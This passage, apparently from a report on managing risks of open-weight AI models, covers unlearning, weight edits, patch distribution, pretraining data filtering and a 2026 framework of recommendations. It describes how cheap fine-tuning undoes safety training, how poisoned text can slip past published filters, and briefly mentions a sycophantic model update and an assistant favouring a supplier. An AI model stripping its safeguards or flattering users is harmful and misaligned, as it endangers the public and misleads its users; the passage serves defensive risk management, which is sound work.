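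Seth and colleagues describe one form of repair that takes seconds and needs no training. It calculates the difference between the weights of a model with safety training and one without it, then adds some of that difference to the damaged model's weights. But methods that make narrower edits depend more on having found the right part of the model. In the persona experiments, editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the misalignment.

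Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge or a behaviour from a model. The company supplies one set of texts to forget and another to retain. In the simplest version, training adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the first set, while the second set helps preserve its other abilities.

Knowledge that a developer tries to remove from a model often remains in the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that further training has consistently undone the leading unlearning and safety fine-tuning methods within dozens of training steps. In tests by outside teams, the best results held for only several hundred steps. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. A company might therefore unintentionally restore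 something the developer had tried to remove when it adapts the model to its own work. Others can deliberately remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

Teaching a model a false or corrected belief is no more dependable. Casper and colleagues note that such edits affect related facts, may not carry over to differently worded questions, and can interfere with other changes.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that only retraining from scratch can guarantee that a particular fault is gone. Retraining for every fault is far too expensive, and a company with only the weights lacks the data and code to do it. Even a retrained model could produce other kinds of unsafe answers, because it generates new text instead of choosing from a list of tested answers.

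### Fixes that never reach the copies

A developer that repairs its model still has to get the new version to users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that proved too sycophantic, and the company restored an earlier version for everyone. It could not do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because it does not control the copies people have downloaded. Users of an open-weight model may never hear about a corrected version, and those who switch to it have to repeat any fine-tuning.

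A software patch normally protects whoever installs it, but Zingg and colleagues point out that patches for some model faults do not. If a model gives dangerous instructions to anyone who words the request cleverly, the likely victims are members of the public who have never used it. A user who wants those instructions has no reason to install the corrected version, and careful users who install it make nobody else safer.

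Downloaded weights do not change on their own, so the purchasing company's assistant will not change without notice, but it will also keep every fault it had at download until someone at the company replaces it.

### Filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data

A developer can avoid some of these problems by removing hazardous material from the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while the best methods applied after pretraining withstood several hundred. In a 2025 study led by O'Brien, a co-author of their review, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. Tse and colleagues add that filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

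Filtering has worked for whole areas of scientific knowledge, such as biological threats, but has not worked well for narrower scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective, and developers often publish too little about their filters for others to work out why results differ. Knowledge with both harmful and useful applications may be especially hard to filter out. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders need to understand attacks.

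The filter in O'Brien's study also mistakenly discarded many harmless documents. A model that has never learned a subject can still use information about it in a prompt. The filtered model answered questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a text containing the answers, so connecting such a model to web search removes some of the protection. Zingg and colleagues warn that someone who knows how a published filter works can write poisoned text that gets past it.

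Even resistance to thousands of training steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that running that many steps could take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though collecting suitable training data might be harder.

A company that downloads a finished model cannot filter the data the model has already learned from, but it can choose a developer that filtered its training data. Filtering would have helped with the purchasing assistant only if the developer had known to look for documents that favoured the supplier.

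### Open problems and the 2026 framework

Casper and colleagues first published their list of 16 open technical problems in October 2025. Several concern what happens when someone modifies a model. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework that recommends ways for developers to manage these problems while they remain unsolved.

| Open problem | What the framework recommends |
|---|---|
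| Nobody can reliably predict which training data lead to which abilities | Filter hazardous data, but combine filtering with other safeguards |
| Unlearning and safety training do not survive further training | Allow for wide uncertainty about how long a safeguard will last |
| There is no standard way to test how modifications affect safety | Before release, test versions altered by fine-tuning, editing, merging, quantisation and other methods |
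| It is hard to trace modified copies | Use watermarks and methods that infer which model a copy came from, although people can defeat both |

Testing only the released version gives a lower limit on the harm a model could do, because someone may modify it later. In the 2026 version of their paper, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. A developer cannot try every combination of training data, settings and methods, and researchers do not yet know which combinations it could safely skip.

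The framework calls for developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, post-training method, architecture, tools or form of release. A company that adapts a model has good reason to do the same, because the developer tested different weights.

Tse and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages, because nobody can recall published weights. A developer can still correct a fault that appears during the early stages. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more users gained access through a service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety tests. After publication, Tse and colleagues' framework relies on download sites and the organisations that adapt or host the model to share the work of monitoring it, but it does not specify who is responsible when a modified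 copy causes harm.
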